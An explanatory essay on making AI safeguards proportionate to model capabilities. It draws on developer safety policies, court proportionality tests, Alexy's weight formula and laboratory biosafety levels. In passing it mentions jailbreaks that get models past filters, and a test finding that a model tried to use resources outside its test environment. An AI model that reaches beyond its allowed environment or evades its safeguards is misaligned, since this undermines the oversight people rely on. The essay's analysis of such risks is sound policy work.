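# Matching AI Safeguards to AI Capabilities: How Proportionality Can Be Made Concrete

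## What does it mean for safeguards to be proportionate to an AI system's capabilities?

In AI safety and AI law, proportionality is the principle that the safeguards around an AI system should match the danger the system poses. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from the system, such as a filter on its answers or a limit on who may use it. Companies include the principle in their safety policies and legislators include it in statutes, usually as a single adjective such as "proportionate", "proportional" or "commensurate". Hardly anyone disputes the principle, but few of those who invoke it explain how to tell whether a particular safeguard is proportionate.

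Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its tests suggest that the model could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. The same model writes good software, explains blood tests and helps chemists design medicines. The company can release the model freely, even letting anyone download it. Alternatively, it can offer the model to the public behind a filter that blocks dangerous biology, restrict it to vetted users, or withhold it.

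Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handled this choice in different ways in 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic limited a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

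### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable currently available, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The models' generality makes choosing safeguards difficult. A developer can unintentionally produce a model that could help with weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

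Developers find out what a model can do by testing it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists three methods for chemical and biological risks: red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model; automated tests; and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the models could match human specialists. Developers want to know the model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of achieving a harmful goal compared with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, a model that only repeats a textbook gives very little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

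Tests can also miss some of what a model can do, so its measured capability is an estimate that may be too low. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model is capable of, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or several attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the resulting error was probably small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, similarly called for more computing time in tests of the newer model, and argued that a finding resting largely on subjective evidence needed an independent check.

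Most frontier developers tie their safeguards to such estimates through capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this general type.

Safeguards work at different points. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and, more broadly, to behave as intended (alignment training). They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Slower monitoring looks for misuse that got through, and staff then fix the weakness that allowed it, often a "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model past its restrictions). Access controls limit who can use which version. Security protects the weights, the file of numbers that training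 produces, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

### From capability to risk

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, while its propensity is what it tends to do. The two can move in opposite directions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology, yet significantly less likely to try to use resources outside its test environment when given a task it could not otherwise complete. For the novice who wants to build a weapon, the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to comply with the request.

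Exposure depends on who can use the model, for what, and under which controls. It can change while the model stays the same, and a capability test would not detect the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in such controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers, and roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges without them.

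Risk is the probability and severity of harm, and it depends on the world outside an AI system as well as on the system itself. It depends partly on whether anyone attempts the harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* covers a 2026 report in which Anthropic described real cases of scientific researchers using its models to work towards such weapons. Evidence like that raises the estimate of risk without any change in what the models can do. Risk also depends on defences. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy on severe risks, Google argues that models able to assist major cyberattacks probably do not warrant the costliest security for their weights, partly because defenders can automate as well. It is less optimistic about biology, where some defences are hard to build.

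Three related terms recur in these policies. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold describes an ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, compares the two kinds of threshold in its *Issue Brief*. Risk thresholds connect most directly to what society cares about, but there is little AI accident data of the kind that lets aviation regulators set a permitted rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Capabilities are easier to measure, and the Forum accepts them as a compromise while calling them "an indirect proxy for risk".

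### What the policies ask for

Anthropic's best-known formula is that AI risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised safeguards proportional to "the nature and extent of an AI model's risks", which would keep protections rigorous "without unnecessarily hindering progress". The formula no longer appears in the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, but it remains on the policy's introductory web page, which Anthropic last updated on 2 December 2026.

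Google also changed its wording between versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The 2025 version called for mitigations, Google's word for safeguards, to be "commensurate with expected impact of a model's risk, thus balancing safety with innovation". The April 2026 version replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" and kept the rest of the sentence. Nothing in the surrounding text suggests that Google meant anything different by the new word. Both versions also describe a process for reducing the risk of severe harm to a level "proportionate to the risk", which is nearly circular because it measures the acceptable amount of risk by the risk itself.

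OpenAI expresses part of the same idea more plainly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". That phrase concerns only protection, while Anthropic's and Google's sentences also consider the burden of protecting. The word "proportionate" in those sentences contains three separate requirements.

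### Sufficiency, necessity and balance

Sufficiency requires safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which someone has to set. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Such an argument is called a safety case if it is structured, backed by evidence and made for a stated use. Deciding what counts as "significantly" more likely still requires judgement.

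Necessity requires that no less burdensome safeguard would protect as well, so whether a safeguard is necessary depends on which alternatives exist. Balance requires that the protection gained justify the burden imposed, including the benefits that users lose. Courts ask similar questions when governments restrict people's rights.

A safeguard can meet one of these demands and fail another. Suppose, in the opening choice, that releasing the model freely would add a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and that a light filter ordinary users never notice would halve it. The filter is worth having, so it passes balance, and it passes necessity if nothing gentler works as well. But if the company has set its limit at 1 in 100,000, the remaining risk of 1 in 2,000 is fifty times too high, and the filter fails sufficiency. Withholding the model may well bring the risk of misuse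 by customers under the limit (theft of the weights would remain possible), but it fails necessity if a strong filter or a vetting scheme would work equally well.

Fable 5 shows how judgements about a safeguard can change within weeks. Anthropic knew at launch that its broad filter would catch many harmless questions and send them to a less capable model. In *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the news site pharmaphorum reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. The company's defence was essentially that it had no precise filter ready and would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. In August it introduced a retrained filter that cut biology-related reroutings by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests.

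From then on, the old filter was hard to defend if the new one protects equally well. Anthropic checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but it gave no figure for how many dangerous requests each version catches. It also gave up a deliberate safety margin, in which the launch filter blocked very probably harmless requests in case some were not. Whether the launch filter was excessive or merely cautious depends on how much protection that margin added, and the 85 per cent figure measures only the burden.

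Balance is harder to achieve because some requests look the same whoever sends them. After the August change, questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If a filter relies only on the text of a request, the narrowest version that stops a weapon-maker may also stop a pharmacologist. Such a filter could be sufficient and necessary, yet the harm from delayed medicine could still outweigh its benefit. Vetting adds information about who is asking. Once a reliable vetting scheme is running, continuing to block a verified pharmacologist starts to fail the necessity test too.

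### One ability, several right answers

Anthropic now sells the same model under two sets of safeguards. Its page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as "the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted organisations and has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. If capability alone determined the right safeguards, both versions should have the same ones.

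The versions differ in their exposure to misuse. A vetted laboratory has identified itself, and by default Anthropic keeps its exchanges for 30 days to check them for misuse. The remaining risks are a dishonest employee or a stolen login. The public version is open to unvetted users, so its filters have to withstand determined jailbreaking attempts. Those filters also affect the performance the public gets. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cybersecurity tasks, the model performed much like the older Opus 4.8 because the filters kept routing the work to that older model.

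Making a model's weights downloadable removes nearly all of these safeguards. The filters run on the developer's computers, so they are not part of the download. The model's training to refuse is included, but Google warns that releasing the weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into the model. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model or take the file back. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a filter might be enough in a hosted product and vetting might be enough in a laboratory, but for a downloadable model the only dependable safeguard is the decision whether to publish the weights.

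Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He is defending his own company's strategy, but the claim is right for hosted models. It holds much less well for models with published weights, because the developer has little influence over them after release.

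Proportionate safeguards also depend on whom the capability helps. Google recommends only a moderate level of weight security for models that give biological uplift to people with low to medium resources, because it considers such people unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A model that gives uplift to a well-funded weapons programme attracts far more capable thieves. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could already give significant uplift to well-resourced groups, even though it judged that the model fell short of the company's next capability threshold for biological weapons. A filter tuned to stop novices addresses only part of the risk from such groups, so protection against them has to depend much more on securing the weights.

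## What does a legal proportionality test ask, and can it be applied to AI safeguards?

When a government restricts a right, judges in Germany, Canada, Britain and many other places use a four-step test to decide whether the restriction is proportionate. They check whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it does anything to achieve that aim (suitability, or "rational connection"), whether a milder measure would have worked as well (necessity), and whether the gain justifies the loss (balancing). A restriction that fails any step is disproportionate. The test has no step for whether a restriction does enough (sufficiency), because it developed to protect against governments that do too much.

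### Pharmacies, narcotics and a bank

In its *Apotheken-decision* (1958), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a Bavarian law that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not undermine the business of neighbouring pharmacies. A fully qualified pharmacist could therefore be refused for reasons outside his control. The court struck the rule down and sorted restrictions on work into three levels. The legislature may regulate how people practise a profession whenever sensible considerations of the common good support the rule. It may require training or qualifications, as long as these are not out of proportion to the goal of having the work done properly. In general, it may exclude qualified people on grounds they cannot influence only to guard against "provable or highly probable serious risks" to a community interest of the highest importance.

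A legislature may move up to the next level only if it can show, with high probability, that measures at the level below it would not control the danger.

Safeguards on an AI model fall into a similar order. Keeping logs and banning misuse in the terms of service regulate how people use the model. Vetting sets a condition that a biologist can meet by proving who she is. Blocking virology for everyone, or withholding the model, shuts out qualified people whatever they do. By the German court's reasoning, a developer could block the whole subject only if it showed that logging and vetting would fail and had strong evidence of danger. That standard of evidence is hard to apply to catastrophic risks, since an attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is not "highly probable". Perhaps the existence of the risk has to be highly probable, and not the attack itself, a distinction the court had no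 reason to draw in a case about pharmacies.

Canadian courts take their version of the test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The Narcotic Control Act presumed that anyone found with narcotics meant to traffic in them unless they proved otherwise. The court accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to limit the presumption of innocence. But it found no rational connection between possession and trafficking, because having a very small quantity of a drug does not show that someone means to sell it. The court also placed the burden of proof on whoever defends a restriction, and required the restriction to impair the right "as little as possible". According to a summary from Simon Fraser University, the court loosened that last requirement in a later case that year, giving legislatures a reasonable margin in place of a "precise line".

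A clear statement of all four steps comes from a case about nuclear proliferation. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered everyone in the financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme, and the bank sued. In a passage reproduced by the UK Human Rights Blog (2013), Lord Sumption wrote that a court must determine whether the objective is important enough to limit a fundamental right, whether the measure is "rationally connected" to that objective, whether "a less intrusive measure could have been used", and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community, given how severe its consequences are. Datar's *Proportionality and judicial deference* describes a later sanctions case in which Lord Leggatt restated the same four points in his dissent.

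In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the bank on this ground by five votes to four. The majority held that the risk was inherent in banking and that comparable banks posed it equally, so singling out one bank was arbitrary. The minority allowed the Treasury more latitude and thought it had good reasons for not acting against every Iranian bank. All nine judges used essentially the same test, so a shared test can help structure a disagreement but may not resolve it.

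### A biology filter, step by step

Suppose a government requires every public AI model to run a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and the filter also blocks some legitimate research. A court could review that law under the four steps. Constitutional rights do not generally bind a private company that installs the same filter voluntarily, but the company can still reason through the same steps in order.

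Preventing mass killing is plainly a legitimate aim, but the government needs to show that it is the real one. The majority in *Bank Mellat* objected that the justification offered in court differed in some respects from the one ministers had given Parliament, and the German judges suspected that the pharmacy rule mainly protected existing pharmacists from competition. The best evidence of the aim is a record, written before the filter went live, of the harm it was meant to prevent. A developer that blocks biology mainly to avoid embarrassing headlines may have a defensible policy, but would have to defend it on other grounds.

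The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy notes in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) that laws rarely fail the suitability test. His example of one that did is a rule that made falconers pass a shooting examination to get a falconry licence. The Department of Justice Canada's guidance, *Section 1*, describes the requirement as a causal link between measure and objective. For the filter, the evidence would be tests showing that the model gives real uplift without it, that the filter stops the steps that matter in making a weapon, and that common jailbreaks do not defeat it. The government would also need to know that the filter runs on every route to the model. Anthropic's filter did not run on its contractors' platforms.

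*Oakes* raises a harder problem, because a filter also infers a dangerous purpose from something that innocent people do all the time. Suppose users send a million biology questions a day, ten of them from would-be weapon-makers, and the filter catches nine of those ten but wrongly blocks one per cent of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless questions a day, and only about one blocked question in 1,100 is dangerous. A block is therefore very poor evidence that an individual user is dangerous. The filter still has a rational connection to its aim, because it stops most of the dangerous requests and does not treat the blocked user as guilty. The severity of the consequences also matters. An accused person who could not rebut the Canadian presumption faced possible life imprisonment, as the extract from the judgment in LawNow shows, whereas a blocked biologist gets no answer or a weaker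 model's answer. The comparison with *Oakes* would be more troubling if the developer closed accounts or called the police because of a single flag.

More laws fail the necessity test. Alexy's example is a German ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. The court held that a label would have protected shoppers just as well. For the biology filter, possible alternatives include a narrower filter, vetting, and monitoring that catches misuse afterwards. To compare them, someone has to run each option on the same dangerous and harmless requests and report how many dangerous ones get through and how many harmless ones it stops. For its retrained Fable 5 filter, Anthropic published only the figure for harmless requests.

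Alexy adds that the necessity test can be used to choose between two measures only if no third interest is at stake. This matters for vetting, which spares a verified biologist the filter but intrudes on her privacy and may exclude a capable researcher who has no institution to vouch for him. Because vetting is then gentler on some people and harsher on others, choosing between it and the filter requires balancing their interests.

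Balancing requires more evidence than the other steps of the test, but usually less is available. The government would have to estimate how much the filter lowers the chance of an attack and what the blocked questions would have produced. Blocked questions are easy to count, but finding out how many delayed a project, and by how long, requires following up with the researchers. Some of the people who lose most will be patients who never hear of the filter.

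### Why AI safeguards also need a floor

The four steps protect people from restrictions that go too far, but they don't identify safeguards that are too weak. A court applying them would approve the light filter described earlier because it halves the risk of an attack and barely burdens users, even though the remaining risk is far above the developer's limit. Having no safeguard would be even less open to legal challenge, since there would be no restriction to review.

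German law has a doctrine for this opposite failure, the prohibition on too little protection (in German, *Untermaßverbot*). In its second abortion judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1993) reviewed a law under which a termination early in pregnancy, after counselling, was "not illegal". The court held that the constitution obliges the state to protect unborn life, and that the state's measures must provide "appropriate and, as such, effective protection" while taking competing rights into account. It struck down the provision but allowed the legislature to rely on counselling instead of criminal punishment early in pregnancy. It also required counselling centres to hold a state licence, submit a written account of their work every year, and have no ties to a clinic that might give them a material interest in terminations.

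One can reject the moral premise of that judgment and still use the structure of the duty. The state must protect people from harm by other private parties, and it may choose the means, but they have to be effective. A statute that let developers release a weapons-capable model after a token test would restrict almost no one, but it could still breach a duty of this kind. The court's concern with conflicts of interest also applies to AI, because a company testing its own model has a material interest in releasing it.

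The German court sets the floor, the minimum protection the state owes, partly by considering competing interests, so the floor is lower when protection would harm those interests too much. A developer's risk limit is normally a fixed number. Suppose that only withholding a model would meet the limit, but that the medicines delayed would have saved more lives than withholding it does. Meeting the limit would then breach the ceiling. The developer can keep to the limit and accept the loss, or revise the limit and say so. Phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" don't make clear whether the company means a fixed floor or one that depends on competing interests.

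### Putting numbers on the balance

Many lawyers think the test becomes a matter of opinion at the balancing step. In reply, Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, proposed a weight formula that scores both the restricted freedom and the protected interest on three quantities. Intensity (I) is how badly the measure harms the freedom, or how badly the protected interest would suffer without the measure. It is scored 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Abstract weight (W) is how important the freedom or interest is apart from the facts of the case, scored on the same scale. Life, for example, outweighs a general freedom to do as one likes. Reliability (R) rates the evidence for those effects, with 1 for reliable evidence, 1/2 for a plausible claim and 1/4 for a claim that is merely not evidently false.

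With *f* for the freedom and *p* for the protected interest, the formula is:

Weight of the freedom = (I*f* × W*f* × R*f*) ÷ (I*p* × W*p* × R*p*)

The restriction is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and stands if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which leaves the legislature free to act or not. Alexy chose doubling numbers because he thinks a right's resistance grows faster than the intrusion on it.

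He tests the scheme on a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks in damages, which the constitutional court considered a serious restriction of free expression (4). In the context of the magazine's running joke about surnames, the first insult did moderate harm at most (2), so free expression outweighed it by at least 4 to 2. The second insult was humiliating and therefore serious (4), so the two sides tied and the damages for it stood.

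The same arithmetic applies to the biology filter. Both sides get equal abstract weight, so those numbers cancel; this is a fair assumption if blocking research also leads to deaths. The filter is a light restriction (1) and its effect on researchers is certain (1), so the restriction scores 1 × 1 = 1. An attack would be a serious harm (4). If the claim that the model makes an attack more likely is merely not evidently false (1/4), protection scores 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the sides tie. If better tests make the claim plausible (1/2), protection scores 4 × 1/2 = 2 and outweighs the restriction, even though the model and the filter are unchanged.

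Withholding the model from everyone is much harder to justify. The restriction is serious and certain, so it scores 4 (4 × 1). A serious harm also scores 4 if the evidence for it is reliable, which only equals the restriction. If the evidence is merely plausible, the harm scores 2 and the restriction is disproportionate. This reflects Alexy's "epistemic law of balancing", under which heavier restrictions need more certain grounds, and it resembles the ladder in the pharmacy judgment.

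The formula can also expose a decision-maker's unstated assumptions. The German constitutional court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it considered the legislature's factual premises no better than "maintainable", which corresponds to 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), protection could score no more than 2. Alexy infers that the judges must have regarded the loss of liberty as moderate at worst. By the same reasoning, a developer that withholds a model on plausible evidence must think either that its users are losing little or that a catastrophe should score above 4.

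### A catastrophe does not fit the scale

A harm that kills a million people deserves more than a 4, but on Alexy's three-step scale a serious harm scores 4 whether it kills one person or a million. Alexy also offers a nine-step scale, which doubles at each step from 1 to 256, and illustrates the extreme case with life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. A harm thousands of times worse than an ordinary serious one would still exceed the top of that scale. Twelve doublings would reach 4,096, but Alexy explains that a lawyer can't just add steps, because nobody knows what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference would be, and nobody can justify a rating that nobody understands. Giving life a higher abstract weight than research multiplies the score by at most another factor of four.

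Probability is a separate problem, because reliability describes how good the evidence is, and very good evidence may show that a harm is very unlikely. A contaminated drug that will certainly kill ten people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million both count as serious harms, but the expected number of deaths from the attack is 10,000, a thousand times as many. If the evidence about the drug is reliable and the evidence about the attack is only plausible, the drug scores 4 and the attack scores 2. A far-fetched claim also keeps a quarter of its weight unless it is evidently false, even if the true chance of harm is one in a billion. Because the scale covers too narrow a range, it gives too little weight to the largest harms and too much to the least likely ones.

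Alexy would probably not regard this as a refutation. He insists that the numbers only illustrate the structure of a legal argument and that constitutional law cannot support fine measurement. Three grades are enough to weigh an insult against a sum of damages, but a developer weighing the inconvenience of a filter against a pandemic needs magnitudes. Alexy does allow a principle to have infinite abstract weight, which makes it an absolute constraint. But if preventing catastrophe had infinite weight, any measure that might help, even a ban on teaching microbiology, would prevail however weak the evidence. For AI, it is better to keep the formula's separate entry for the quality of the evidence and replace the 1, 2 and 4 with estimates of probability and severity where possible.

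### Do safety and research have a common measure?

Some critics think the weighing itself makes no sense, so better numbers would not satisfy them. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when they have no common measure, and on this view security and freedom of research are incommensurable. Jürgen Habermas concluded that judges who balance do so "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Francisco Urbina argues in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that if balancing means getting the most of some quantity, no such quantity exists, and if it means open-ended moral reasoning, the test gives a judge little guidance that she did not already have.

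The objection is weaker when applied to risk. A filter that delays a vaccine causes deaths, and so does the attack that the filter might prevent. Expected deaths therefore give a developer a common measure for comparing the two, though in practice it lacks the data to estimate them. But a count of deaths leaves out the biologist's loss of privacy and the unfairness of a vetting scheme that favours famous institutions, so the objection still applies to those harms.

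Alexy answers that judges compare how much each thing matters from the standpoint of the constitution, not the things themselves. He argues that from this shared standpoint, apparent incommensurability is only disagreement. This works much less well for AI companies, because a safety policy is the company's own document, and the pharmacologist whose questions it blocks never agreed to it. Alexy concedes that incommensurability returns "once the common point of view is given up", which describes the position of a developer and its critics rather well. A statute that named the harms to prevent and the freedoms to protect would restore part of that common point of view.

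Two other defences of balancing require less. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, uses marginal social importance as the common scale. The court compares the extra benefit of a measure over the next best one with the extra harm it does. This suits AI safeguards well, because developers usually choose between a broad filter and a narrower one, rather than between safety and research as such, and can try to measure the difference. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who defend Alexy's approach, argue that a decision-maker can rank two losses without a unit for measuring either. Ranking is enough when a filter blocks a few questions and the danger is grave and well documented. It doesn't settle the matter when a small, certain loss must be weighed against a tiny chance of an enormous one, as is usual with frontier models, because the decision then depends on how many times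 worse the enormous loss is.

Timothy Endicott accepts that the interests are often incommensurable but denies that this makes the decisions arbitrary. Courts routinely resolve such conflicts. Judges sentence burglars, for example, even though no scale converts a burglary into months in prison. He bases this defence on the court's authority to settle the matter, and whether a company has any comparable authority is a question about who should judge.

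In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), Stavros Tsakyrakis objects less to the missing unit than to the pretence that proportionality stands outside moral reasoning, when applying it involves moral choices. Alexy replies that his formula requires moral argument from the start, since the court in the *Titanic* case had to decide that the word "cripple" was humiliating before it could assign a 4. That is a good reply for a court, which publishes its reasons, but the objection is stronger for AI safeguards because the inputs look technical. A block rate of one per cent seems like a measurement, but somebody at the company had to decide that losing help with virology is a "light" burden for the virologist, and she may never see the argument for that decision.

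As *How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* points out, the case against balancing "only has practical bite if there are convincing alternatives". One alternative is to stop after the necessity test, without balancing. For an AI model, that would mean setting a risk limit and then choosing the least burdensome safeguard that meets it. The developer does not have to weigh medicine against safety every time it adjusts a filter, but whoever sets the limit has already done so. Choosing a limit of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 means judging how much useful research people should give up for a lower chance of disaster.

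## How do biosafety levels match containment to danger, and how far does the comparison hold?

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have for about fifty years matched their precautions to the danger through specific equipment, rules and buildings, rather than a general duty to be proportionate. In the United States they use four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on these in 2023 and later revised its own system.

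The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The table follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), an outline by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

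| Level | Microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood; not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with needles, disinfection of surfaces and waste | Gloves; no containment equipment | Ordinary room with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Linked to human disease; moderate risk | Limited access, health programme for staff | Biosafety cabinet for work that may splash or create airborne droplets | Autoclave (steam steriliser) available |
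| BSL-3 | May cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled | Controlled access; live material leaves only inside two containers | Cabinet for all work with live microbes; respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row; air flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Frequently fatal, can infect through the air, no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suit with its own air supply | Airlocks, sealed walls, separate ventilation |

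A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. At BSL-2, it protects workers during certain procedures that throw droplets into the air. At BSL-3, the main worry is infection through the air, so staff open live samples only inside the cabinet. The room is also kept at lower pressure than the corridor, so that if something escapes the cabinet, air flows into the room when someone opens the door. A BSL-4 laboratory also separates workers from the room's air, because an infection there may be untreatable.

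### The microbe does not fix the level

Risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4, classify microbes rather than laboratories. *Risk Groups*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, gives the NIH definitions. Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable or preventable, and they pose a high risk to individuals but a low risk to the community. Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually cannot be treated or prevented, and they pose a high risk to both individuals and the community.

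The right biosafety level depends on the work being done as well as the microbe's risk group. HIV belongs to group 3, yet ASPR notes that a project's risk assessment may correctly conclude that BSL-2 is enough. The virus does not spread through the air, so inward airflow adds little protection when a technician tests a blood sample. Growing large, concentrated quantities of the same virus may need stricter containment. The assessment also has to consider the procedure, the equipment, and the training and health of the person doing the work. The core principle of CDC's manual is "protocol-driven risk assessment", and the manual is advisory because no single document could cover every combination of these factors.

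Biosafety rules treat unclassified microbes cautiously by default. NIH (2013) warns that an agent missing from the lists for groups 2 to 4 does not automatically belong to group 1; someone has to assess it from its known properties and its relatives. Florida State University's *BSL-4* describes a stricter rule, under which laboratories should handle close relatives of BSL-4 agents at BSL-4 too until they have enough data to decide whether a lower level will do.

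### Containment before the evidence

Scientists first adopted this kind of matching when they could barely estimate the risk. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The next year researchers met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to resume. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead under "a commensurate scale of containment", with the strictest protection at the beginning.

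They described four grades of containment, from minimal to high risk, and provisionally assigned types of experiment to each. For example, DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses, so researchers were to copy it only in moderate-risk facilities, inside bacteria that could barely grow outside a laboratory. They could switch to ordinary bacteria once they had characterised a particular piece of DNA, and move to a low-risk facility once safer strains became available.

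The weakened bacteria were a form of containment. Berg and colleagues expected them to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude", which could allow laboratories to loosen physical precautions once the bacteria had been rigorously tested. The group thought a few experiments should be put off because no existing containment was good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

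NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Not everyone trusted scientists to set their own precautions. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Containment*, Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a citizen board to check whether the guidelines protected the public. Later evidence was mostly reassuring, and in 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the commonly used laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt.

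Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for starting with strict rules and loosening them later. It is weaker evidence that the strict rules prevented a disaster, since the experiments may have been harmless all along.

### Why WHO loosened the link

The 2020 edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* goes further than the US manual. It separates a hazard from the risk it poses. For example, a dangerous microbe in a sealed tube is a severe hazard but may pose very little risk. The manual sets core requirements for all laboratories. If a risk assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures, and for the most dangerous work it adds maximum containment.

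WHO gives two reasons for no longer equating risk groups with biosafety levels. First, laboratories with little money can spend it on the precautions that reduce their actual risk. A laboratory could buy the better biosafety cabinet it needs with money that might otherwise have gone to a ventilation system. Second, work on the same microbe can vary greatly in risk. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while growing the live virus required heightened precautions.

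This flexibility requires someone to do the assessment well. An inspector can check quite easily whether a room has two doors and inward airflow, but needs more expertise to see that a scientist has misjudged a procedure. The US manual already asks for risk assessment within its four levels, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to. Under either one, staff in a properly built laboratory can still make a wrong assumption about the work done there.

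### Which level for a transmissible bird flu?

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had worked in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions, and critics argued that such a virus belonged in BSL-4.

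The official definitions could support either containment level. Antiviral drugs and experimental vaccines existed for H5N1, which fitted group 3 and BSL-3. But group 3 is also defined by a low risk to the community, and a flu virus that spread easily among people with no immunity would pose a very high one. Experiments could not settle how severe the disease would be in people. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it, and the death rate among confirmed human cases was probably an overestimate because doctors missed mild infections.

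Supporters of BSL-3 also pointed out that few BSL-4 laboratories existed, so a higher level would exclude many capable flu researchers. Flu scientists paused the work in January 2012, and the pause eventually lasted a year. Canada decided that laboratories must handle these viruses at its highest level, while the United States settled on an enhanced BSL-3. Both governments had essentially the same facts, so their disagreement was partly about how much the number of potential victims should count when a treatment exists. A four-step scale includes that judgement in the definition of each step without making it explicit.

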